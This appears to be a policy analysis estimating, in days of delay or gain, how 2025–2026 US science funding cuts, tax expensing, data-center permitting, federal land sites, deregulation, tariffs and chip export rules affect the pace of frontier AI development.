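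### What studies of public research found

The best evidence on the value of marginal grants comes from medicine. *What if NIH had been 40% smaller?* (Azoulay, Clancy and colleagues, 2025) uses NIH reviewers' scores to identify past grants that the agency would not have funded with a 40% smaller budget. It then checks whether the patents behind new drugs cite papers that came from those grants.

More than half of the small-molecule drugs that US regulators had approved since 2000 had a patent that cited at least one of those papers. Only a few per cent had a more direct link, a patent that acknowledged one of the grants itself.

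A citation doesn't prove that a drug depended on the paper. The inventors might have managed without it, or another lab might have published the same result. But the study does show that the grants that reviewers liked least were still useful to companies, so an agency that funds fewer grants can't assume it will lose only its worst research. That probably applies to computing too, as the history of deep learning suggests.

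The two industries are less alike in how quickly they can use research. A drug usually needs a decade or more of development and clinical trials, while an AI company can test a published method in a week. Drug companies also have to list the patents that protect their products. Frontier developers often keep their training methods secret, so nobody can trace their use of university research in the same way.

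*The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) tracked business productivity across the whole economy for up to 15 years after changes to federal research budgets. It covered five agencies since the Second World War and included only changes that Congress had made for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy.

They found that more public non-defence research raised productivity, but only after about eight years. They first estimated the return at 150–300%, and later revised it to 140–210%. A 140% return means that an extra dollar of public research capital raises the economy's output by $1.40 a year. They also attributed a fifth to a quarter of business productivity growth since the Second World War to government research.

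These returns are very high and are a strong argument against cutting research in general, but they provide little evidence about when the next frontier model will arrive. The estimate averages over everything from crop science to space flight, and the benefits go to the whole economy, so a cut could do the country great economic harm without changing OpenAI's schedule.

### Whether frontier companies still need universities

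The opposing argument is that companies now produce most frontier progress. According to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024 came from industry, up from 60% in 2023. Ahmed and his colleagues found that industry built 96% of the largest models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010.

AI companies have far more money than academic researchers. NSF planned to spend $965 million on AI in fiscal 2025, about 2% of OpenAI's annualised revenue of over $40 billion. University groups can't afford to train frontier models. Companies also produced some of the most important recent ideas. For example, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017.

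The same Stanford report found that universities were still the leading source of highly cited AI research. But citation counts probably overstate universities' importance to frontier developers, because companies now publish fewer of their best methods, and unpublished methods can't be cited.

FlashAttention suggests that universities can still contribute ideas that need few chips to test. Dao and his colleagues showed that their method worked using only a modest number. Ideas that require thousands of chips to test will come mainly from companies, but a company can't easily predict which of the ideas that need few chips will matter.

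The argument is also weaker for the supply of researchers than for the supply of ideas. Frontier developers hire experienced researchers from each other but rarely train new ones from scratch, so someone else has to. As AI systems take over more research work, developers may need fewer new PhDs, in which case the cuts would do less harm by the time they take effect.

### Whether the cuts push researchers into companies

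Less public money could even speed up frontier development for a while. Young researchers who can't find university jobs and professors who can't pay for students are more likely to join developers, which offer high pay and far more compute.

In Whitfill et al.'s model, 10% more staff growth would speed up a developer's progress by about 1%, or four days a year. The benefit would be immediate, while the loss of students takes years to appear. But frontier developers already attract far more applicants than they hire, so having a few more professors available may not change how many people they employ.

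The gain would also be temporary. Suppose a professor leaves for a company, the university doesn't replace her, and she would otherwise have produced one PhD graduate a year. Her current students finish with other supervisors, so the losses begin after about five years. If 70% of the missing graduates would have gone into industry, then by the seventh year companies have lost more researchers than they gained.

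Professors who stay may turn to companies for money instead. Peter Stone, who heads the school of computing at the University of Texas at Austin, is increasingly seeking private investment from foundations and from firms such as Lockheed Martin and Honda (Wall Street Journal, 2026). These sponsors can keep some labs running, but their priorities may differ from those of frontier developers.

Research can also become less open when private sponsors replace federal funding. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) studied researchers at 22 American universities whose fields had suddenly lost a large share of their federal funding. They published less and founded fewer high-tech companies, but produced more patents. The paper concluded that private sponsors had replaced some of the federal money and kept more of the results for themselves. If the same happened in AI,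 one company might get an idea sooner while the others got it later or not at all.

### How much the cuts could delay frontier models

Perhaps a quarter of American computing doctorates depend on NSF money, though that share is a guess. If NSF supported 46% fewer of these students, in line with the fall in new awards, the number of computing PhD graduates would drop by about 12%. Under Whitfill et al.'s model, a developer that hired only new American PhDs would then be delayed by about four days for each year the shortage lasted. With the cut in student support that the White House requested for 2027, the delay would be about six days per year of shortage. Either delay would begin around 2031.

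A loss of ideas is harder to estimate. Whitfill et al. put the gain from better algorithms at about 3.5× a year. Suppose a tenth of that gain depends on federally funded academic work, and that work shrinks by 40%. Algorithms would then improve 4% more slowly. If g is again the yearly growth of compute, the developer falls behind each year by

**0.04 × ln(3.5) / (ln(3.5) + ln(g))**

in years. This is six days if compute grows 5× a year and eight days if it grows 2.5×. The developer would lose that much again in every year the cuts continued, so ten years of them would add up to two or three months.

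Both estimates depend on guesses that could easily be wrong by a factor of three. They also assume that research contributes at a steady rate, when most papers contribute nothing to frontier models and a few contribute a lot. A decade of cuts might delay frontier AI by much less than two months, or it might prevent a discovery as important as reinforcement learning.

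## Measures of 2025 meant to speed up AI development

The Trump administration tried to speed up AI development in 2025 by repealing rules, promising faster permits and cutting taxes on investment. The tax cut is probably the most valuable to frontier developers, although Congress did not write it with AI in mind.

| Measure | Date | What changed in law | When it could first matter |
|---|---|---|---|
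| Repeal of the 2023 AI executive order | 20 January 2025 | Ended reporting duties for developers | At once |
| Withdrawal of the worldwide chip-export rule | 13 May 2025 | Stopped the rule two days before companies had to comply | Within months |
| One Big Beautiful Bill Act | 4 July 2025 | Faster tax deductions for equipment and research | In 2025 |
| AI Action Plan | 23 July 2025 | Nothing by itself | When agencies act on it |
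| Order on data-center permits and federal land | 23 July 2025 | Told agencies to shorten reviews and offer sites | After one to three years or more |
| Order against state AI laws | December 2025 | Told agencies to challenge the laws | If courts or Congress override a law |

### What full expensing is worth on a server

A company normally deducts the price of a server from its taxable profit over several years, rather than all in the year of purchase. It follows a fixed schedule, which for computers is called five-year depreciation. The deductions fall in six tax years because the schedule assumes that the company bought the server halfway through the first. A deduction next year is worth less than the same deduction now, so the table discounts later deductions at 8% a year.

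| Tax year | Share of the price deducted | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| 3 | 19.2% | 16.5% |
| 4 | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| 6 | 5.8% | 3.9% |
| Total | 100% | 87.6% |

Under full expensing, the company deducts 100% in the first year. With a 21% tax rate, the gain is

**21% × (100% − 87.6%) = 2.6%**

of the server's price. By the delay formula, a 2.6% discount puts a developer ahead by 6 days if compute grows 5× a year, or 10 days if it grows 2.5×.

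The old law already allowed some of this. Under "bonus depreciation", a company could deduct part of the price at once and put the rest on the ordinary schedule. EY (2025) lists a bonus of 40% for equipment that entered service in 2025 and 20% for 2026, after which it would have ended. The new law made the bonus 100% permanently, for equipment acquired after 19 January 2025. Its value compared with the old law therefore rises over time:

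| Server enters service in | Old bonus | Gain from the new law | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 40% | 1.6% | 4–6 days |
| 2026 | 20% | 2.1% | 5–8 days |
| 2027 or later | none | 2.6% | 6–10 days |

These figures apply to equipment, not to a whole data center. Servers, networking gear and cooling equipment qualify, according to Quartz, but the new law's separate deduction for buildings is for those used in manufacturing. If 78% of a project's cost qualifies, as in CCIA's breakdown, the 2.6% falls to 2.0%.

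Full expensing is worth more at a higher discount rate. At 15%, which might suit a builder with expensive debt, it is worth 4.3% of the price, or 10 to 18 days. But many companies that pay that much for capital have no taxable profit, so they can't use the deduction yet.

### Research costs

Since 2022, companies had been unable to deduct research costs in the year they paid them. MUFG's *The OBBBA Made Permanent Changes to the US Tax Code* (2025) contrasts the old five-year schedule for domestic research with the new immediate deduction. The old schedule allowed 10% in the first year, 20% in each of the next four and 10% in the sixth. At 8%, those deductions were worth 83.0% of the cost, so the new law gains the company

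**21% × (100% − 83.0%) = 3.6%**

of what it spends on research in the United States. For a developer that rents all its compute and uses it only for research, that is a gain of 8 to 14 days. Real developers also use much of their compute to serve customers, and they could already deduct that part as an ordinary business expense.

The two gains shouldn't simply be added, because a rented chip produces a research deduction for the developer and a depreciation deduction for its owner. But a company that buys servers for its own research can gain more than either figure, because the old rules treated depreciation on research equipment as a research cost, which the company had to spread out a second time. Removing both delays is worth about 5.3% of the price of a research server bought in 2026, or 12 to 22 days.

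Companies must still take 15 years to deduct the cost of research done abroad. A developer that moves a researcher to London because of a visa problem therefore can no longer deduct that person's salary immediately.

### Cash in the first year

Full expensing affects the timing of a company's tax payments much more than the total. Suppose a profitable company bought $1 billion of servers in 2026. Under the old law, it would have deducted 36% of the cost in the first year (the 20% bonus, then a fifth of the remaining 80%) and cut that year's tax by $76 million. Under the new law, it deducts the full cost in the first year and cuts that year's tax by $210 million.

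The company has an extra $134 million in 2026 and pays it back through higher taxes over the next five years, when it has nothing left to deduct for those servers. But if it buys $2 billion of servers in 2027, it saves another $336 million on the new servers and pays back only $54 million on the old ones. As long as its spending keeps growing, the company can keep postponing its taxes.

The extra cash matters most to a company that has taxable profits but can't borrow. If such a company spent the whole $134 million on servers, it would have 13% more servers than planned, which would put it 29 to 50 days ahead. Google and Meta can borrow cheaply, so their benefit is close to the interest they save, which the 2.1% figure measures.

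### What the largest companies reported

Amazon paid $2.75 billion in federal income tax in 2025, down from $7.63 billion in 2024, although its American profits rose 45% to nearly $90 billion. In Rzeczpospolita's *Amazon płaci miliardy mniej podatku. Zyski jednocześnie rosną* (2026), the company explains that faster deductions change only the timing of its taxes. If its tax payments had grown as fast as its profits, it would have paid about $11 billion, or $8 billion more than it did. That difference is about 5% of the $161.4 billion in operating cash flow that Amazon (2026) reported for the year to June.

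Microsoft owed $2.46 billion in current federal tax on $101 billion of American profit in its 2026 financial year. *Microsoft Reports a 2.44 Percent Federal Tax Rate* (Gardner, 2026) finds that this was $18.7 billion less than the company would have owed at the full 21% rate. Accelerated depreciation accounts for two thirds of the difference, about $12.5 billion, and the immediate deduction of research costs for $1.5 billion. Gardner works for the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a liberal think tank that opposes these tax breaks.

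Microsoft gained less than the $12.5 billion from the 2025 law, because some of that amount comes from depreciation rules that already existed and Microsoft will have to pay most of it later. In the server example, a company that postponed $134 million of tax gained about $21 million. At the same ratio, postponing $12.5 billion would be worth about $2 billion.

ITEP's *Six Companies Reaped Record-Setting $83 Billion in Federal Tax Breaks Last Year* (2026) puts the tax breaks of Alphabet, Google's parent company, at $18.4 billion and Meta's at $13.7 billion. These totals also include older tax breaks, because ITEP counts everything that brings a company's tax rate below 21%.

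Meta's accounts are harder to interpret because the company expected to pay much less tax in cash but also recorded a $15.93 billion charge in the third quarter of 2025. It recorded the charge because the corporate minimum tax made some of its future deductions less valuable. In February 2026 the Treasury eased that minimum tax for companies with research costs they had not yet deducted. *An $8 billion Treasury break helped bring Meta’s tax rate to 2%* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Meta then recorded a benefit of $8.03 billion. This reversed about half of the earlier non-cash charge, so it didn't give Meta $8 billion to spend on chips.

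Gioino also describes a dispute over the older research tax credit. Seven senators say that Meta claimed it by describing its AI data centers as experimental "pilot models", and that the credit saved the company $6.6 billion from 2023 to 2025. Meta defends the claim by saying that building the centers involves real experimentation. A credit is worth more than a faster deduction because the company never pays it back. But Meta was already using the credit before 2025, so it doesn't count as a change in policy here.

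The research firm Zion estimated in 2025 that the new tax law would save 369 large companies $148 billion in cash taxes, or 8.5% of their free cash flow. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Cash Windfall From Trump's Tax Law Is Starting to Show Up*, 38% of that would go to Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft. Their share comes to about $56 billion.

### Developers without taxable profits

OpenAI and Anthropic have lost money for most of their history. A developer with no taxable profit can't cut its tax bill by deducting a server, so the deduction instead adds to the loss it carries forward to later years. If it makes its first taxable profit five years after buying the server, it will by then have deducted 94% of the price even on the ordinary depreciation schedule, so full expensing gains it almost nothing.

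Most of the chips these companies use belong to cloud companies, which take the deduction themselves. Cloud companies may pass some of the saving on through lower rents, but they had little reason to do so in early 2026, when rental prices were rising by about 30%.

The change for research costs can help a loss-making developer much sooner. For example, a company with $10 billion of revenue and $12 billion of US research costs has lost $2 billion. In the first year of the old schedule, it could have deducted only $1.2 billion of those costs, so it would have owed about $1.8 billion in tax on a taxable profit of $8.8 billion. (Losses and research costs from earlier years would have reduced the tax.) Under the new law, it owes nothing. A fast-growing developer with large revenue could therefore benefit more from the research deduction than from full expensing.

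### Whether the tax cut led companies to buy more

Critics call the deductions a windfall for companies that would have spent the money anyway. Gardner said in Faler's *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives* (2026) that the idea of companies building AI because of the tax laws "doesn't pass the laugh test". Part of the tax cut was certainly a windfall, because about $16 billion of tax breaks went to equipment that companies had bought and put to use before the law passed, and so can't have brought those purchases forward (Senator Warren's office, *Corporations to claim $16B from retroactive GOP tax break, federal report says*, 2025). The Joint Committee on Taxation, which estimates the cost of tax bills for Congress, put the ten-year cost of full expensing at $362.7 billion.

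Past studies find that faster deductions increase investment. Michel's *The “Windfall” Narrative Around OBBBA Expensing Misses the Point* cites research by Eric Zwick and James Mahon, who found that investment in eligible equipment rose by 10.4% to 16.9% under similar American tax breaks between 2001 and 2010. An increase of that size would put a frontier developer 22 to 62 days ahead, several times the gain from the lower price alone. Kevin Hassett, the director of Trump's National Economic Council, and two co-authors also found that investment responded strongly to the 2017 tax cut. One of them describes the results in FREOPP's *The Most Pro-Growth Component of Tax Reform*.

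However, Zwick and Mahon found the strongest response among small companies that were short of cash, while frontier AI development depends on very large companies that have plenty of it. The Congressional Research Service estimates in *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* that the 2025 law lowered the cost of using business equipment and buildings by 2.3%, which is close to the server figures above, and expects the effect on investment to be fairly small.

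The tax at stake is also small compared with what companies spend on AI. *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, by Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, estimates that denying full expensing to AI data centers would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, or about $3 billion a year. Goldman Sachs expects American AI spending to approach $600 billion in 2026. The paper opposes the change but estimates that it would reduce long-run growth by less than 0.05%.

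A chip shortage reduces the benefit further. If factories can't make more chips, a tax cut for American buyers mostly lets sellers charge more. Under the same assumptions as the earlier tariff calculation, sellers would raise prices by about 2.0% and American buyers would pay only 0.7% less. Those buyers would gain 2 or 3 days instead of 6 to 10, entirely at the expense of buyers abroad.

### Permits for data centers

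A data center needs a federal environmental review only if a federal agency has to act, for example by issuing a permit to build on wetlands or by leasing public land. Large AI sites are usually on private land, where state and local officials grant most approvals. Faster federal reviews therefore can't do much for a typical site, but they could help with the gas pipelines and power lines that supply it.

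The July 2025 order, in the Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), covers data centers that add more than 100 MW of demand and the equipment they depend on. It tells agencies to:

- find or create categorical exclusions, which free a whole class of projects from detailed environmental study
- assume that a federal loan or grant for less than half of a project's cost doesn't trigger a review
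- put projects on a public dashboard with deadlines for each permit
- consider a single nationwide permit for building in wetlands and streams
- offer federal land, including former industrial sites and military bases

Public reports don't identify any AI site that won its approvals or opened sooner because of this order, and the Wilson Center's audit of August 2026 found no finished data center attributable to the wider Action Plan. The order is still recent for projects of this size. Even a permit issued six months early in 2026 might not bring chips into use until 2028.

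The gain could be large for an individual site. If a site supplied 5% of a developer's compute and opened a year early, the developer would be 11 to 19 days ahead during that year. The developer would gain this time only if the federal permit was the last thing holding up the site, and would gain nothing if it was also waiting for a transformer, for example.

### Data centers on federal land

The federal land programme has produced the most specific projects. The Energy Department owns large sites left over from the nuclear weapons programme, some of which already have roads, water and strong grid connections.

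| Site | Planned size | Progress by late July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paducah, Kentucky | 1.8 GW | Developer chosen, tenants not yet announced |
| Portsmouth, Ohio | 10 GW | Partnership announced, planning of power lines begun |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | 1 GW | Developer chosen for lease talks |

WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant* (2026) reports that the investment firm Brookfield will develop the $100 billion Paducah site. State regulators still have to approve the site's power contract. The Department of Energy expects construction to finish in 2031, but the partners' joint statement, quoted in Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky*, gives 2032. At Savannah River, the engineering company Amentum needs a lease, permits and several security reviews before it can build (MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data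 Center Project*).

This programme predates the July order, as the department named 16 possible sites in April 2025. Joe Biden had signed an order on AI infrastructure, including the use of federal land, six days before he left office, and Trump's July order revoked it. Some federal sites might therefore have gone ahead under either president.

None of these projects can speed up the development of a frontier model before the end of the decade unless a first phase opens years ahead of the rest. After that, the gain depends on where the investors would otherwise have built. If Brookfield would otherwise have spent the $100 billion in Texas, the only gain from building at Paducah is the time saved by using the site's existing roads and power lines.

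### Which repealed rule had slowed a frontier model

The 2023 executive order required developers to tell the government about very large training runs and to share the results of their safety tests. It did not require permission to start training. Repealing it saved some staff time, but the order had not forced any developer to hold back a model. The order had also told agencies to make it easier for foreign AI experts to get visas, so part of the repeal worked against faster development.

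The AI Action Plan set out "nonbinding policy goals" (McDermott Will & Emery, *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”*). It called for agencies to find and remove regulations that hold back AI. Few such regulations existed at the federal level, because Congress had never passed a general law on how companies may train AI models.

The administration also tried to limit state AI laws. *White House Unveils Sweeping AI Action Plan to Boost Development* (Lai, 2025) reported that the Action Plan urged the government to withhold federal funds from states with burdensome AI rules. Three weeks before the plan's release, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from the tax bill. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so companies still have to follow state AI laws until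 a court or Congress overrides them.

No state rule was delaying frontier models in late 2024 either. California's governor had vetoed the most demanding proposal that September. SB 53, which the state passed a year later, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Like the repealed federal order, it doesn't make them wait for approval.

Deregulation may still have prevented a delay. Supporters can reasonably argue that without the change of administration, the federal government would have expanded the 2023 reporting requirements into stricter rules, such as mandatory testing before release. A three-month approval process for each model would have delayed releases by far more than the tax cut could speed them up. But the government had not adopted such a process by late 2024, so preventing it doesn't count as a speed-up relative to the law at that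 time. The benefit to frontier development also has to be weighed against the risks that such tests would be meant to detect.

### Chip sales to the Gulf and China

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide export rule, in January 2025. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* explains that it would have required licences for certain advanced chips anywhere in the world and, for the first time, controlled exports of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argues that the rule would have stifled innovation and burdened companies with paperwork.

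Companies never had to comply with the rule, so withdrawing it left them with the same obligations they had in late 2024. It would have affected American developers mainly when they wanted to build abroad. The rule offered large American cloud companies a general authorisation if they kept most of their AI chips in the United States and close allies. This condition might have increased compute inside the country while making it harder to use foreign sites with plentiful power and money.

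The Gulf is the main example. Trump announced AI agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in the same week that the Commerce Department withdrew the rule. Chips in Abu Dhabi can still help frontier development if American companies train models on them, and OpenAI plans to use a large site there. Gulf funds have also invested in OpenAI and xAI, which spend some of that money on compute. But if Gulf companies mostly use the chips for their own services, American developers have fewer to buy.

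Chip sales to China are harder to defend as a way to speed up American AI. Chinese companies don't rent their chips to OpenAI, and the H200 competes with Nvidia's newer products for some of the same memory and factory capacity. If China received a tenth of the chips that American developers would otherwise have bought, those developers would be delayed by 24 to 42 days. The licence condition in the January 2026 export rule is supposed to prevent such a diversion.

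Nvidia's high margins already give it enough money to order more chips, which weakens the argument that revenue from the sales would help finance more production. Larger sales could still persuade memory makers and chip factories to expand, because they would depend less on demand from a few American companies. That expansion would take at least two years, while any diversion of chips from American developers would happen immediately. The sales would therefore have no effect on American developers in the short term at best, but could help them in the long term.

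Chinese developers would gain compute in either case. If one of them were close to having the world's best model, the sales could speed up progress at the global frontier while slowing American companies.

### Government backing as a signal to investors

The administration's best case rests on the combined effect of its measures on investment. Lenders and chipmakers have to commit money years before a data center earns anything. If they believe the federal government supports the buildout and won't obstruct it, they may commit more money or accept lower returns. Jones Day's *White House Releases Plan to Build US AI Infrastructure* (2025) describes the Action Plan's infrastructure section as an effort to shorten development times and "derisk private investment".

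A signal that reduced interest rates by one percentage point would speed up a developer that depends entirely on debt by another 6 to 10 days. On a builder's five-year site loan, repaid in equal yearly instalments, cutting the rate from 8.5% to 7.5% lowers each payment by 2.6%. That is the same saving as full expensing on a server, and a company benefits from the lower rate even if it has no taxable profit.

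It is hard to find evidence that the 2025 tax law sped up investment. The White House's *The One Big Beautiful Bill Is Igniting an American Business Boom* (2025) collects statements from companies that praised the law. In one, Johnson & Johnson welcomed the certainty the law gave to its $55 billion investment plan, but the company had announced that plan before the law passed. OpenAI's site in Abilene was also under construction before Trump took office.

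AI investment has grown enormously since then, as the signal theory predicts. But AI companies' revenues have also grown enormously, which would attract investors under any government. Separating the two effects would require comparing similar projects with and without federal support, and the federal sites are too new for that.

As part of a trade agreement with the United States, Japan is to provide $33.3 billion for 9.2 GW of gas power to supply the Portsmouth project. Private lenders might have hesitated to finance so much generation for a single customer. If the plant is built on time, it will be the clearest case of government backing that produced extra power for AI, though the money is for electricity rather than chips.

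The tax cut could also keep interest rates higher. Federal debt has passed $40 trillion, and Faler reports that bond investors are pushing up the government's borrowing costs. Companies usually borrow at higher rates than the government, so their rates tend to rise too. If the extra debt raised a builder's interest rate by one percentage point, the increase would cancel the benefit of full expensing on a site financed entirely with borrowed money.

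Investors also have to consider how long the support will last. Full expensing is permanent in law, which should make it more useful than a temporary bonus for planning a site that opens in 2030. But Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Warner want to curb it for data centers, and a July 2026 POLITICO poll found that more Americans oppose data centers than support them. A lender deciding on a ten-year loan can't assume the next Congress will keep the deduction.

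## How the policies compare, and whether the net effect was positive

The policies in force have probably changed the pace of frontier AI development by days, or a few weeks at most. The table gives larger figures only for a tariff that has not taken effect and for a few cases that depend on an assumed loss or gain of compute. "Later" means a policy delays a developer, and "sooner" means it puts one ahead. The ranges cover compute growth of 2.5× to 5× a year.

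| Policy | Input | Status in December 2026 | Size | Effect on a frontier developer | When developers feel it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tariff of January 2026 | Compute | In force, large data centers exempt | 25% on a few older chips | 0–2 days later | Since 2026 | Strong |
| Duties on metals and electrical equipment | Compute | In force | 1–3.5% of a site's cost | 2–14 days later | Since 2025 | Fair |
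| $100,000 H-1B fee | People | Courts have blocked it, appeals continue | $100,000 per new worker from abroad | 0–4 days later | 2025–2026 | Fair |
| Limits on foreign students | People | Screening and entry bans in force, courts stopped other limits | 18% fewer new foreign students in 2025–26 | Up to 4 days later per year | From about 2030 | Weak |
| Fewer science grants | People, ideas | Awards still low, Congress refused the deepest cuts | 46% fewer new NSF awards | About 4 days later per year from lost people, 6–8 from lost ideas | From about 2031 for people, unknown for ideas | Very weak |
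| Curbs on wind and solar power | Compute | Tax credits ending, courts lifted some permit freezes | 53–59% less new clean capacity by 2035 | 12–20 days later if 5% of compute is missing | Around 2030 | Weak |
| Faster tax deductions | Capital | In force | Up to 4% of a site's cost | 0–17 days sooner | Since 2025 | Strong on the saving, weak on the response |
| Faster permits and federal land | Compute | In force, no finished site | A few very large sites | 11–19 days sooner if 5% of compute arrives a year early | From about 2028 | Weak |
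| Larger tax credit for chip factories | Compute | In force for factories begun by 31 December 2026 | 35% instead of 25% | No estimate | 2029–2032 | Weak |
| Repeal of the 2023 AI order | All | In force | The order had not held back a model | About 0 | Since 2025 | Strong |
| H200 sales to China | Compute | Allowed under licence | Volume unknown | 24–42 days later if China took a tenth of developers' chips | Since 2026 | Weak |
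| Wider 25% tariff on chips and servers | Compute | Planned, terms unknown | 15.6% of a site's cost | 33–58 days later | From 2027 | Fair |
| New H-1B and OPT fees | People | Proposed | Up to $203,265 per graduate | About a day later | From 2027 | Fair |

The evidence is strongest for effects whose size can be determined from the text of a law or a company's accounts, and weakest for estimates that depend on guessing what students or scientists would otherwise have done.

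### Who avoided the costs

A tariff on servers could have hurt frontier developers more than any other cost, but they were exempt from it, and they could easily pay the flat fees. The $100,000 H-1B fee is about 0.001% of the revenue Anthropic had reached by the end of 2025, but 5% of a year's spending for a startup with a $2 million annual budget.

Startups did not always do worse, since the January chip tariff exempts them too. But a startup that rents from a data center too small for the exemption may still pay the tariff indirectly.

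Universities got the least protection. They cannot pay to avoid a fall in federal grants, and DHS would charge them first for the proposed OPT fee. They would be exempt from the proposed $103,265 H-1B fee, but the $100,000 fee applied to researchers they recruited abroad.

A wider chip tariff may again favour large companies if it exempts those that commit to American production, because a large chipmaker can promise to build a factory and a small server maker probably can't.

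Courts and Congress also kept several of the delays short. The immigration law firm Pabian Law (2026) notes that a judge blocked the four-year limit on student stays one day before it was due to begin. Congress rejected the proposal to cut NSF's budget by more than half. The small effects in the table are therefore weak evidence of what would have happened if the administration had got everything it asked for.

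### A low and a high case for 2027

The short-run total covers only policies that have taken effect and that developers would notice by 2027. It leaves out the H200 sales because nobody has shown how many chips they took from American buyers. Cost changes multiply and the delay formula takes their logarithm, so the days of delay from each policy can be added.

A profitable company that buys a server for its own research saves about 5.3% of the price in tax. If IT equipment is 78% of a site's cost, as CCIA assumes, the saving is 4.1% of the whole site's cost, equivalent to 10 to 17 days.

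| Days, if compute grows 2.5× a year | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Chip tariff | −2 | 0 |
| Metals and electrical equipment | −14 | −4 |
| H-1B fee | −4 | 0 |
| Tax deductions | 0 | +17 |
| Total | **−20** | **+13** |

If compute grows 5× a year, the totals are −13 and +8 days.

In the low case, the developer has no taxable profit and rents its chips from cloud companies that keep their tax savings. It also loses a tenth of a year's staff growth to the H-1B fee, a larger loss than the evidence suggests. The high case assumes a profitable developer that uses all its servers for research. No such company exists, since Google and Meta also use their chips to serve customers.

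The policies probably speed up a developer like Google by a few days. If half its servers do research, the deductions speed it up by about 7 to 12 days, and the metal duties delay it by about a week. The policies more likely slow OpenAI and Anthropic by a few days, unless the new deduction for research costs saves them tax they would otherwise have owed. These differences are smaller than the errors in the estimates, so the short-run effect on the frontier could be positive or negative.

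The low case is a delay of about two weeks. For comparison, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks over safety concerns. The pause may have delayed the company by less than that, because it covered only some of the training.

### Why the long-run effects don't belong in the total

The short-run figures describe a fixed gap, while the losses of researchers and ideas accumulate each year. Combining the two would require knowing when each loss starts and ends, and Congress and the courts are still deciding much of that.

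The long-run estimates are also much less certain. A tax saving is nearly the same for every server, but the loss of ideas depends on whether the cuts happen to prevent an important discovery.

### If AI systems do more of the research

The loss of students may matter less if AI systems can do much of their work by 2030. An appendix to the paper by Whitfill and colleagues offers a way to think about this. It makes the rate at which algorithms improve depend on

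**E^(1−α) · L^α**

where E is the compute available for experiments, L is research labor, and α is between 0 and 1 and measures how much labor matters. The appendix counts only human researchers in L. Suppose instead that AI systems can replace them at a fixed rate and supply three quarters of all research labor. A given percentage loss of human researchers then has a quarter of its former effect, so a delay of four days a year becomes one day.

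AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. A developer relying on them would lose both experiments and the labor to design them if it lost compute. Visa policy would therefore matter less, and tariffs, power supply and chip exports would matter more.

The calculation would be wrong if human and AI researchers do different jobs. If AI systems can run any experiment but still choose poor research questions, research will be limited by the few people who choose well, and losing one of them will slow it more than such a loss does now.

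Ideas may split in a similar way. FlashAttention solved a well-defined problem, and anyone could quickly check whether it worked, so an AI system might have found it without the Stanford group. It is less clear that one would have replaced the early work on reinforcement learning, which took about forty years to reach ChatGPT. Both of these are guesses, and the main model of Whitfill et al. deliberately excludes a feedback loop in which AI systems improve their own software without more chips.

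### Four choices that decide the sign

The low case depends on whether an exemption counts as help. If the administration gets credit for not charging a 25% duty on chips and servers, the result changes from a delay of 20 days to a gain of 38. Compared with the policy of late 2024, the exemption is worth nothing, because there was no such duty then. The Cato Institute makes the same point, saying that almost every industry got this treatment before the new tariffs.

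Tariffs on other industries may have pushed some investment towards data centers, but that would justify counting only the investment that moved as a benefit. If the whole exemption counted, a government could improve its record by threatening a higher tariff and then not collecting it.

The net effect depends on whether the period ends in 2027 or 2035. The tax deductions already have most of their effect, while the losses from science cuts have barely begun. At 6 to 8 days a year, five years of lost ideas would add up to a delay of 30 to 40 days, more than the largest gain from the deductions. If NSF soon returns to its usual number of awards, the loss would be much smaller.

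Some of the measures meant to speed up AI will also take until the 2030s to have their effect. They include new chip factories, the sites on federal land, and power lines and other grid upgrades, for which the Wilson Center lists about $1.9 billion in Energy Department funding. Federal regulators have also ordered all six regional grid operators they oversee to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centers. The audit found no sign yet of shorter waits for connection, but by 2030 a shortage of power could limit developers more than a shortage of researchers. In that case, these measures might outweigh the loss of students.

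The net effect depends on whether it is measured for the United States or for the world. Until chipmakers change how much they produce, a tariff shifts computing abroad and a tax deduction draws it back, but neither changes the world total much. Likewise, a student who trains and works abroad may be a loss only to the United States.

Export controls can even have a positive effect on one of the two measures and a negative effect on the other. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that rents Chinese companies computing power above 12 million in total processing performance, or roughly 750 H200s.

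The rule could leave more chips for American developers and slow Chinese ones. That would speed up frontier development in the United States but could slow the world's frontier if a Chinese developer were close to leading. American companies keep many of their foreign options because the rule exempts certain US-related parties in Southeast Asia and Brazil and approved companies in the United Arab Emirates.

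The net effect depends on whether money or physical supply limits compute. If chips and power equipment are scarce, companies pay the metal duties and keep their tax savings without building much more or less, so the net effect is close to zero. If money is scarce, the deductions could matter far more than in the high case. A profitable company that couldn't borrow might gain 29 to 50 days by spending the postponed tax on servers. A developer with no taxable profit would gain no time from the deductions and would bear the full cost of the duties.

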